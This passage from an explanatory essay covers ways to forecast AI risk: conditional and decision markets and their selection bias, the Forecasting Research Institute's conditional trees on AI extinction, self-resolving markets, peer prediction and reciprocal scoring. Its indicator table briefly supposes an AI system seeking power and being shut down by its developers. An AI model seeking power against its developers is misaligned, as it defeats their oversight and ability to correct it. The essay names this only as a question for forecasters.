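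The foundation could make up for this by multiplying its maximum loss by twenty. Its expected cost would go back to what it was, but it would have to set aside $200,000 for the life of the market, and Ben would need $264,000 to move the price to 20 cents.

Ford ran into a version of this problem in the mid-2000s, when its employees traded on whether customers would like a car feature if Ford tested it. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes the economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied these markets. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of interest, yet their prices stayed well above zero. Ford later said it hadn't shown some features to customers, and it may have refunded those trades. An employee who was sure customers would dislike a feature might therefore have earned nothing by betting against it.

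The essay's preferred explanation is instead that the price includes what the decision to test reveals about the feature. Someone who thinks an in-car vacuum cleaner is a silly idea should think a little better of it on learning that managers chose to test it. Ford's data can't separate the two explanations, and the essay describes this evidence as limited.

### Why the price does not show what a treaty would do

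The same effect can make a good policy look harmful. Suppose AI may turn out to be dangerous or benign, and a treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe either way:

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments sign a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a treaty | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe without one | 20% | 1% |

The overall chance of a treaty is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%, and 18 of those 25 points come from the dangerous case. Someone who hears that governments have signed should therefore put the chance of dangerous AI at 18/25, or 72%, and someone who hears that they haven't should put it at 12/75, or 16%.

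A perfect conditional market would show a 7.3% chance of catastrophe with a treaty (0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 0.5%) and 4.0% without one (0.16 × 20% + 0.84 × 1%). The treaty itself roughly halves the risk, from 6.7% if governments refused to sign regardless of how dangerous AI was to 3.4% if they signed regardless. A reader could easily conclude from the market prices that it nearly doubles the risk. Traders have no reason to correct these misleading prices, because anyone who bet as though the risk with a treaty were 3.4% would lose money on average.

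Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D to illustrate confounding in conditional prices. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin does little. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015.

The 7.3% can still help the foundation judge how worried to be once governments have signed a treaty, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to lobby for one.

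### Can a market still guide a decision?

Robin Hanson, who designed the LMSR, proposed decision markets in 1999. In a decision market, an organisation compares the conditional prices for its options and chooses the one with the best forecast. Hanson calls a government run this way a futarchy. His critics argue that selection distorts the prices even when the prices alone determine the decision.

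In Dynomight's main example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may pay more for coin B, because its holders win if it always lands heads. If somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price collapses and its holders get a refund.

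Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed coin B's type 24 hours before the close. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders had bid B far above A before the reveal, as Dynomight predicted, but that the final prices were right because everyone then knew B's type.

Hanson calls this decision selection bias. It arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. His remedies are to announce when the decision will be made, decide immediately after the last trades, and let people with inside information trade, so that the price reflects everything the decision-makers know.

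Dynomight replied with a version in which nobody knows when the market will end. Each day, the organiser is equally likely to close the market or to reveal coin B. Half the time the market closes first and the bet on B stands. Otherwise it stands only if B always lands heads. The bet therefore stands 79.5% of the time and pays out 59% of the time, so the break-even price is 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents. If the market closed before the reveal, the organiser would flip the worse coin. Hanson accepts that these prices are biased. He would instead hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

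*Futarchy is parasitic* argues that the bias needs no outside information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a market would approve it only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for "prosperity if approved" than for "prosperity if rejected", and the market approves the bull. In the essay's model, this effect is strongest when nobody is sure how the economy is doing, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

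The main question is how much a trader can learn from the final decision that she didn't know when she bet. Hanson's remedies reduce that amount, but the essay holds that enough always remains to matter. One commenter on Dynomight's post thinks the problem mostly affects options that are unlikely to win. In a market on cancer treatments, people might overpay for "amputate the left leg" because they get a refund unless tests show that amputation is best. They would sell if doctors seemed about to amputate. The best option could then still have the highest price, though the prices of the losing options would mean little. The two-coin example shows that the best option need not have the highest price when important news can still arrive.

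Nobody knows how large the bias usually is, because the only evidence is a coin game designed to expose the flaw and Ford's ambiguous data. Hanson's remedies are practical if the foundation is choosing between two of its own grants. It can announce a date, let its staff trade and decide within the hour. The remedies don't help with a treaty, because governments choose their own signing dates and act on information that traders can't see. The foundation could at least wait to open the market until most of the evidence about AI's dangers is public. If traders knew that AI was dangerous, the two prices would be 10% and 20%, which is the right comparison.

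### Deciding by coin toss

Deciding by coin toss removes the selection effect, because the toss doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Hanson has suggested randomising a small share of decisions, but this achieves little if the market also counts the ordinary ones. If a coin toss settled 5% of treaty decisions in the example, the prices would be 7.0% with a treaty and 4.1% without. The treaty would look beneficial only if coin tosses settled more than about 43% of decisions.

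The alternative is to count trades only when a coin toss makes the decision, and refund the rest. The price then measures what the action would cause, but trades are very unlikely to count. *No, Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* considers cancelling 99.9% of markets, and a commenter points out that a trader won't spend an hour on a 0.1% chance of earning part of a $10,000 subsidy. Rarely counting trades also makes manipulation cheap. In *Futarchy is parasitic*, a bad contractor props up its own price in a market that counts 1% of the time, while officials follow the price in 80% of the remaining cases. The contractor could afford to risk about 158 times the value of the contract.

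Larger payments can restore the traders' incentives. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that forecasters have an incentive to be honest exactly when every option has some chance of selection and the sponsor divides each score by that chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes such a market, which can give the option with the best forecast most of the chance of selection.

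Suppose the foundation funds the project it prefers 90% of the time and a second project 10% of the time. When it funds the second project, it pays ten times the usual amount on forecasts about it. A forecaster's expected payment is then the usual amount (0.1 × 10 = 1), so she gains nothing by trying to influence the choice. But the foundation's largest possible loss on those forecasts rises from $10,000 to $100,000, and one time in ten it has to fund the project it thinks is worse.

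*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying forecasters to predict an observable proxy for a decision's consequences, so that their pay doesn't depend on the decision and the sponsor can always choose the best option. A proxy can also help with a question that resolves far in the future.

### Tying a distant question to a near one

An indicator is an event that settles soon and is evidence about a later one. The foundation could subsidise a market on an indicator that settles within a year, and separately ask forecasters how likely the ten-year milestone is given each result. Selection isn't a problem, because the foundation wants to use the indicator as evidence about the milestone, not to estimate its effect on the milestone.

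Suppose the indicator is whether a robot will assemble a model kit from written instructions by the end of next year. Yes shares cost 30 cents. Forecasters put the chance of the milestone at 80% if the robot succeeds and 45% if it doesn't. The law of total probability combines the three numbers:

P(milestone) = 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 45% = 55.5%

If the indicator's price rises to 50 cents, the forecast for the milestone rises to 62.5%. When the contract settles, the forecast becomes 80% or 45%, and the foundation can choose a new indicator for the following year. At 4% a year, a one-year contract has a no-trade band of 4 cents, compared with 33 cents for a ten-year contract.

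However, the market covers only the easier part of the forecast. An error of 5 cents in the indicator's price changes the result by less than 2 points. If the 45% should have been 35%, the result is wrong by 7 points, and no one-year contract can correct it. The two conditional estimates have to come from a panel of forecasters or a slow conditional market. If the robot succeeds, nobody will find out whether the 45% was right.

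The foundation also has to choose an indicator that is informative about the distant question. One measure is the percentage of the uncertainty about that question that learning the indicator's outcome should remove on average. Uncertainty here is measured by entropy, as for the LMSR's starting price. The robot indicator removes about 8%. An indicator that is certain to happen removes none, and neither does one that wouldn't change anybody's mind about the distant question.

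### The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to look for good indicators of extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branch is an event that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. Here the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

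The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and extinction risks and three superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot, and could win $1,000 if one of these events led to a top question. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so they were not a typical group of AI researchers.

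The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. Thirteen questions, including two popular ones from Metaculus, went into a longer survey with about 20 minutes per question. The eight superforecasters answered all of them and eleven experts answered a few each. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%.

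The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each group expected the answer to remove:

| Indicator | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
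| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high and safety efforts are weak | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from Metaculus) | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

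The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, the best of which scored 0.28%. Nine of the thirteen questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten, and the interview questions that settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The platforms' users had not been trying to write indicators of extinction, so the result shows that popularity is a poor guide to usefulness but doesn't show that the new questions are very informative.

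Single answers also account for much of the ranking. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant. The one-minute screening was unreliable too. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the team had drawn at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

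Indicators are more informative in combination. Seven superforecasters judged all sixteen combinations of outcomes on four top questions. Their risk estimates would be about eleven times as high if all four bad events happened, and about a third as high if none did. But two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey some months earlier, a bigger change than most single indicators would have caused.

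Even the direction of an update can depend on wording. Worried experts expected a higher risk if AI systems took away people's rights. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's companion study of 22 people, in which worried participants would have lowered their estimates after disasters that killed many people, mostly because they expected society to react.

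All these scores depend on people predicting how they would change their own minds. The first questions settle around 2030, and the researchers suggest that a follow-up study could check the predictions then. In the meantime, a sponsor faces a trade-off between informative indicators and early settlement. The most informative indicators in the table settle in 2050 or 2070, and even the best 2030 indicator would have a no-trade band of about 11 cents today.

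### Conditional AI markets that already exist

The institute posted its best questions on Metaculus and Manifold, but very few people traded or forecast on them. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* had two traders, who traded 230 mana in total. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has four conditional pairs linking the extinction question to the indicators. A related conditional question about whether governments would respond adequately to a million deaths from AI had 34 forecasters.

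One can check the Manifold prices for consistency with the law of total probability. The conditional market put the chance of extinction at 34% if AI takes away people's rights by 2030 and 8% if it doesn't. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which had five traders, gave that event a 34% chance. Together these prices imply a 17% overall chance of extinction. Replacing the 34% chance of disempowerment with the 7.9% from sixteen forecasters on Metaculus' question of the same name lowers the result to 10%.

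The power-seeking indicator implies a 34% chance of extinction, twice the figure from the first indicator. The conditional prices for extinction were 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking system by 2050 and 13% if they don't. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting*, which had eight traders, put the chance of a shutdown at 66%. The prices may come from different days, but news is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

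Other conditional AI markets are no busier. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase* had ten traders, and it refunds everybody if no system meets the Metaculus criteria for AGI by 2050. *Request for comments on AI-related prediction market ideas* proposes a market on whether prioritising corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from people, will produce safe results. The market would pay out only if the first company to build AGI had prioritised corrigibility.

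According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the important questions about AI tend to be distant, conditional or hard to resolve, while the big platforms can make more money from sport. On the institute's Manifold market, a trader who corrected the inconsistent prices would have to wait until 2100 for any profit, which would be in play money.

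## Paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome

A sponsor could pay forecasters before the outcome is known, based on how each forecast compares with other people's. Forecasters would get the money within weeks, soon enough for even someone who expects extinction to spend it. The sponsor could also ask questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how a treaty signed tomorrow would change the risk of a catastrophe if nothing else changed.

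The simplest scheme pays people for giving the same answer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of two strangers who earn money if they put the same label on a photograph. One of them recognises an Iberian lynx, but writes "lynx" because the other probably won't know the species. A forecaster who has discovered something new about AI has the same reason to leave it out of their forecast.

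### A market that pays by its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that gives forecasters a reason to use what only they know. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a new one.
2. After each report, a program stops the market with a small, fixed probability.
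3. When the market stops, the last few forecasters get a flat fee.
4. Everybody else gets paid, or has to pay, according to how their report changed the forecast's distance from the final one.

The program measures that distance by cross-entropy. If the final forecast is r, the cross-entropy of an earlier forecast q is −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals r. A forecaster who moves the market from p to q receives b times the reduction:

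r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the LMSR's payment averaged over Yes and No, using the final forecast r as the probability of Yes. Traders could also buy shares as usual. With a final forecast of 84%, a Yes share would pay 84 cents and a No share 16 cents.

Suppose the foundation runs such a market on its ten-year milestone, starting at 50% with b at 14,427. Each forecaster does some research and finds one piece of evidence, which is either encouraging or discouraging. If AI is going to reach the milestone, 70% of the evidence is encouraging, and if it isn't, 30% is. One encouraging find therefore raises the forecast from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 84%. The market happens to stop after ten people, at 84%, and the last six take the flat fee. The other four get:

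| Forecaster | Evidence | Change in the forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Encouraging | 50% to 70% | +$2,957 |
| Ben | Discouraging | 70% to 50% | −$2,957 |
| Cara | Encouraging | 50% to 70% | +$2,957 |
| Dan | Encouraging | 70% to 84% | +$816 |

Ben reported honestly but lost money because he was unlucky in what the others found. His report was still a good bet when he made it. He put the probability at 50%, so he expected the final forecast to average 50%, which would have given him a profit of about $1,258.

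The foundation pays $3,773 plus six fees. It can never pay more than $10,000 plus the fees, because all the payments depend on one final forecast.

The random stop matters because anyone who knew they were last could set the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a stopping probability of 1/(T + k), where T is the number of scored forecasters the sponsor wants on average and k is the number who get the fee. With an average of twenty scored forecasters and six fees, the chance of stopping after each report is about 4%. Each forecaster then has a 79% chance of being scored, which gives them a reason to do the research.

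### When lying would pay

The fee for the last few forecasters is meant to stop people from misleading the person who sets the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a forecaster who has two possible findings. Suppose Ada reports first, and her research could leave her believing either 49% or 99%. It leaves her believing 49%. She expects about $3 from the foundation's market if she reports that, but she makes about $9,200 if she reports 99% and the next person believes her, has only weak evidence and sets the final forecast.

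The lie becomes less profitable as more people with evidence of their own report after her. Suppose each later forecaster finds evidence of the 70/30 kind and trusts Ada's report:

| Forecasters after Ada | Final forecast she expects after lying | Expected profit from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $8,900 |
| 3 | 97% | $7,900 |
| 5 | 94% | $5,600 |
| 10 | 82% | −$2,300 |

With nine or more people after her, honesty pays better. If hundreds followed, their evidence would bring the forecast back to the truth, and she would expect to lose about $24,000 by misreporting. The more the later forecasters know, the better their final forecast can replace the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough. The answer is six if everybody's evidence is of the 70/30 kind, but more if one person may have much stronger evidence than those who follow.

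They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest. The proof assumes that:

- forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other
- they all started from the same probabilities before seeing any evidence
- different findings lead to different forecasts, so people can work out from a forecast what its author found
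- once the outcome is given, one person's evidence reveals nothing about another's
- every finding is at least slightly informative, and none is conclusive

Most of these are also standard assumptions for ordinary prediction markets, but a failure does more harm here because no outcome corrects the price. The assumption of a shared starting point is the least realistic for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25%, while its worried experts put it at 17%. If an expert expects a superforecaster to set the final forecast, she earns most by reporting something near 0.25%, whatever she believes. The sponsor would largely determine the answer by choosing whom to invite.

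The independence assumption is also doubtful. If ten forecasters have read the same news story or consulted the same AI model, their agreement provides little more evidence than one person's opinion.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists had been paying people by comparing their answers for years before anybody built this into a market. In the peer prediction method that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, people report their evidence, and the organiser uses each report to predict somebody else's. The payment is a proper score for that prediction, for example

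b ln P(Ben's report given Ada's report)

With the 70/30 evidence, an encouraging find means a 70% chance of the milestone. If Ada reports one, the organiser therefore predicts that Ben's evidence will also be encouraging with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If she reports a discouraging find, the prediction is 42%. Suppose b is $1,000 and Ada's evidence is encouraging. She expects to lose $680 if she reports it honestly and $732 if she lies, so honesty saves her $52 on average. The organiser can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up paying.

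The organiser has to know the 58% and the 42% beforehand, which is plausible for product reviews but not for a new question about AI. Ada and Ben could also agree to say "encouraging" whatever they find. Each would then lose only $545, so they would earn more than by reporting honestly, and the organiser would learn nothing from their reports.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't need the organiser to know any probabilities. Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

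ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of AI researchers say that the milestone will arrive within ten years, but the average prediction was 25%. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

The score rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. It encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. Ada therefore expects the average prediction to understate how common her true opinion is. The method needs many respondents and, like the self-resolving market, assumes that they start from the same prior beliefs.

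Few respondents could follow this reasoning, which limits how much the payment can influence their answers. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. He attributes this to complexity, since people can't respond to an incentive if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay. He doesn't yet recommend using the schemes in science, policy or business.

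### Two groups that forecast each other

Reciprocal scoring is much easier to explain. The sponsor divides good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to

prize − c × (forecast − median forecast of the other team)²

where c is a number the sponsor chooses. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten post, explains the idea as a search for an obvious meeting point. If each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural place to meet.

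Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this in two studies. For the first, they recruited 1,284 people online, after exclusions, to forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather about four weeks ahead. They told one group that the five forecasters closest to the real outcomes would win $100 each. They told another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. The remaining group knew that a draw would decide the prizes. The errors in the table are medians on a scale where the draw group's average is 0 and lower is better:

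| | Prizes by draw | Prizes for matching the outcome | Prizes for matching superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433 | 423 | 428 |
| Error of central forecasts | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Error across the whole range of forecasts | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 |

Paying people to match the superforecasters produced central forecasts as accurate as paying them to match the outcome did, and clearly more accurate than the draw did. Scoring against the outcome did slightly better across the full range of estimates, which included very low and very high ones.

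The result is encouraging, but it tests only half of the idea. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters that was not predicting them in return. The panel had an excellent record on questions whose answers were due within a month, so predicting its forecasts was nearly the same task as predicting the truth. A panel forecasting the arrival of human-level AI has no such record.

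The second study used two real teams of about a dozen forecasters each. In August 2020 they spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how thirteen policies would change that number if the government introduced them immediately. This wording avoids the confounding that distorts conditional markets.

The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021 (1 would be an identical ranking). They expected a bundle of mask rules, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, over 40,000. Some of the ranking fits later research, but Karger and colleagues concede that several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had thought the best single policy. However, the order in the forecasters' question was stricter than most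 real ones.

The median forecast of total deaths for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,000, and 317,000 had died by the end of September. Forecasters who agreed closely about policies underestimated deaths in both years. Paying each team according to the other's forecasts can't correct an error that both teams share.

Some forecasters also adjusted their answers to the scoring. Of the 19 who replied to an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 admitted sometimes reporting something other than their real belief, typically about 15% away from it. Karger and colleagues have a decent answer to the worry that people will leave out private information. If each member of a fifty-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But that helps only if whoever finds the article convinces their teammates. Colluding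 is easier, because two friends on opposite teams only have to exchange numbers.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range questions of this kind, alongside ordinary accuracy scores on questions that do resolve.

### Agreeing on nothing

The main objection to all these schemes is that people who expect each other to ignore the evidence do best by ignoring it too. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. Once each expects the others to give a particular answer, none of them gains by giving a different one.

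The researchers propose to fix this by including at least one person who is known to work hard whatever the others do. The others then have to work hard to match her. A sponsor can make this more likely by recruiting people who care about their reputation and asking them to publish their reasoning.

Srinivasan and colleagues can't remove the uninformative equilibrium from their market, but they make it unattractive. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody after the first forecaster improves on the previous forecast, so the later forecasters who are scored earn zero. Honest forecasters expect to earn more than that. But the first forecaster can earn a lot if the number is far from the starting price. Suppose everyone expects everyone else to report 99%. The first person to report it collects about $9,200 from the foundation, and anybody who then moves the forecast to an honest 49% loses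 about $9,500.

Forecasters on AI questions have many published numbers they could settle on, such as Metaculus's median date for human-level AI or the dates company executives announce. Copying a well-known figure saves a forecaster weeks of work, but the foundation would then be paying for a number that was already available for free.

The experimental results are mixed. *Self-Resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) compared ordinary markets, which paid on the real outcome, with self-resolving markets, which paid on their own closing price. Six people traded over ten rounds on the percentage of black balls in an urn, after seeing a few random draws. In each round, three people traded in each kind of market, and the markets closed at a random moment. The average squared error was 0.033 in the ordinary markets and 0.012 in the self-resolving ones.

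Nearly all of that difference comes from one round, in which an ordinary market closed at 72% when the true figure was 28%. Without that round the averages are 0.014 and 0.013, and the ordinary market was closer to the true figure in six of the other nine rounds. With ten rounds and six people, the experiment shows only that a self-resolving market can work.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think traders take the question at face value because it is the only thing they can all be sure the others have seen. One participant, asked afterwards, couldn't think of anything else to bet on. The researchers also compare these markets to the stock market, where traders pay attention to profits even though nobody ever announces a share's correct value. But companies pay dividends, so share prices are not purely guesses about other people's guesses. The experiment also asked about an urn, whereas AI questions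 can attract celebrity predictions and people who want the public to believe a particular number. The researchers say they did not test manipulation.

Lehmann cites a 2014 experiment as evidence that people paid by peer prediction can collude to raise their rewards. He also describes a study of Australian film revenues in which people beat random guessing when scored against the group's median, but were much more accurate when scored on the truth. The two sets of questions differed, so the scoring may not have caused the gap. However, he reports that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of rare events about as much as scoring them on the outcome.

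In one set of markets, traders bet real money on whether 44 published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. According to one trader, some of the repeat studies took so long that the organisers settled seven contracts at the last market price. This is weak evidence about self-resolving markets, because the organisers seem to have improvised the rule after the trading, so the traders had presumably bet on the studies and not on how other traders would bet. The settlement also didn't show whether those seven prices were right.

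### Settling each year against a later price

A sponsor could shorten the wait by dividing an ordinary contract into a chain of yearly contracts. Each would pay the price of the next year's contract, except the last, which would pay on the outcome. A commenter in a forum discussion of AI forecasting suggested this design, and another replied that it gains nothing if the prices stay wrong.

Suppose Yes costs 45 cents and Ben thinks the probability is 20%. He buys No for 55 cents. To match a bond at 4%, he needs No to reach 57.2 cents by next year, so the Yes price has to fall by at least 2.2 cents. If other traders still think the probability is 45% then, he gets his 55 cents back and has lost a year's interest. If the Yes price falls evenly to 20 cents over ten years, he gains 2.5 cents a year, which is a 4.5% return in the first year but only 3.2% in the last. Over the decade he makes 25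 cents, the same as someone who bought one ten-year contract and less than a bond would have paid.

The chain helps only if Ben expects people to agree with him soon, and in that case he could have sold them an ordinary share anyway. The chain does guarantee that he can sell at the market price, which is useful on a question with so little trading that he might not find a buyer.

It can also cost the sponsor far more. If the program scores everyone against a single final forecast, the foundation's loss has a fixed limit. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the program scores each person against the forecaster a fixed number of steps later, because traders can profit by moving the forecast back and forth between extremes. In the foundation's market, a move from 10% to 90% would cost it about $25,400 if the next reference price was also 90%, and traders could move the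 price back the following year.

A sponsor could also settle the market against the price of a separate market open only to experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams object that a sponsor who already knows who the experts are has less need of a market.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, August 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, a worldwide platform where people and AI systems would register forecasts about the middle of the century. It borrows from futures markets, where traders exchange standard contracts for later delivery, settle gains and losses daily, and can sell their positions at any time. Forecasts about 2050 would earn provisional scores at regular intervals, based on near-term indicators and later forecasts. The platform would label these scores separately from verified facts.

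Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a futures price has to meet the real price of the goods on the delivery date, whereas a forecast about 2050 has no such check for decades, and noise or sentiment may dominate it. They propose adding peer prediction as an "artificial anchor", but this anchor consists of other forecasts and can become wrong along with them. They also warn that AI forecasters with similar training will make similar mistakes, which peer prediction would reward. They report no experiment and leave open how to combine the provisional scores.

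### Settling a few questions at random

Some questions could be answered now for enough money. For example, specialists could repeat a published AI safety experiment, or spend months testing whether a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even if there is only some chance that the sponsor will check the answer.

Suppose the foundation has fifty such questions, and each investigation costs $20,000. Settling them all would cost $1 million. It could instead take forecasts on all fifty, draw five at random, investigate those for $100,000 and refund the deposits on the rest. To keep the incentives the same, it would multiply the payments on the five by ten. With a subsidy of $1,000 per question, its largest loss on forecasts is $50,000 either way, because it knows in advance that it will settle exactly five. But forecasters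 bear more risk, since somebody who could have lost $100 on a question now has to deposit $1,000.

*Replication Markets* (2020) reports that markets paying on the results of actual repeat studies correctly predicted whether 73% of 104 social science findings would hold up. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 162 social scientists traded on 41 studies, knowing that the organisers would repeat only the twelve with the highest prices, the twelve with the lowest, and two chosen at random. If the random two came from the remaining seventeen, a study in the middle had about a 12% chance of being repeated. A sponsor that wants equal effort on every question should choose all the questions to resolve at random, because traders have less reason to research a contract that looks likely to end in a refund.

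A small chance of a real settlement could also keep forecasters in a self-resolving market from agreeing on a number they don't believe. Suppose the foundation announces a 10% chance that it will ignore the final forecast and pay on the real outcome, with interest, in ten years. A forecaster then does best by reporting 10% of her own belief plus 90% of the final forecast she expects. If everybody believes 49% but expects a final forecast of 99%, each should report 94%. Since they can all work this out, they should expect 94% instead and report 89.5%, and so on down to 49%, the only forecast they would both expect and report. Real people may stop after a step or two of this reasoning, and nobody has tested it.

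### Leaving the judgement to future AI

A forum post on forecasting suggested delaying settlement until AI can investigate hard questions cheaply. People would forecast now, and a highly capable AI system would judge the answers soon after AGI arrived, if that happened within, say, thirty years. The proposer thought there was at least a 20% chance that legal contracts would remain valid for a couple of years after AGI. The design suits questions that are costly or complex to answer, such as whether a company's safety tests in 2026 missed something important, but it doesn't help with questions about when AGI will arrive.

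Commenters objected that money might be worthless after AGI, because everyone would be either dead or living in abundance. They also argued that people's beliefs about how well AGI will go would affect both their chance of winning and their chance of being paid, which would bias the prices. The proposer replied that people would probably still care about their share of a much larger economy, and that those who did could take over the bets of those who didn't.

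The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who argued that the chance of a question never settling reduces the expected reward for research by the same percentage. If there is a 20% chance of payment and the wait is ten years, a $10,000 prize is worth less than $1,400 today at 4% interest. Long waits also prevent good forecasters from reinvesting their winnings and learning from their mistakes. The commenter gave such a system less than a 4% chance of adding over $1 million more value than simply paying some smart people for their opinions. The proposer gave a 2% chance that people would consider the idea useful in ten years.

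Forecasters would also have to predict the judgement of something more intelligent than themselves, perhaps with very different values. And somebody would have to decide that AGI had arrived, which brings back the problem of wording. A sponsor could avoid that problem by naming a date instead. The rules might say that in 2029 a panel will put the question to the three best publicly available models and publish their reasoning. That would shorten the wait to about two years, but forecasters who expect all three models to make the same mistake would still be paid for predicting it.

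## Surveys paid by scoring rules, and AI forecasters

Schemes that pay forecasters early all depend on what other forecasters say. The foundation could instead use a scored survey, where each forecaster states a probability and receives a payment under a proper scoring rule once the question resolves. Payment depends on the real outcome, as in an ordinary market, but forecasters don't have to lock up money.

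### What delay does to a score

Suppose the foundation offers Ada up to $1,000 under the quadratic score. If she believes q and reports r, her expected payment in today's money is

D × $1,000 × (1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²)

The discount factor D multiplies the whole amount, so she still does best by reporting r = q. She stakes no money that she could have put in a bond instead. Ben, who believes the probability is 20%, would move the ten-year market only from 50 cents to 46, but in a survey he would report 20%.

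The sponsor has to pay on the same date whatever the outcome. If the foundation paid for a Yes as soon as AI reached the milestone, but for a No only after ten years, Ben would value the Yes payments more because they would come sooner, and he would earn most by reporting about 23.5%. Paying everyone at the end of year ten removes this distortion, but not the one that arises if AI changes what a dollar is worth.

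The reward for honesty is tiny. If Ada reports a forecast 5 points away from what she believes, perhaps to avoid embarrassing her employer, she loses $1,000 × 0.05² = $2.50 on average, or about $1.70 in today's money.

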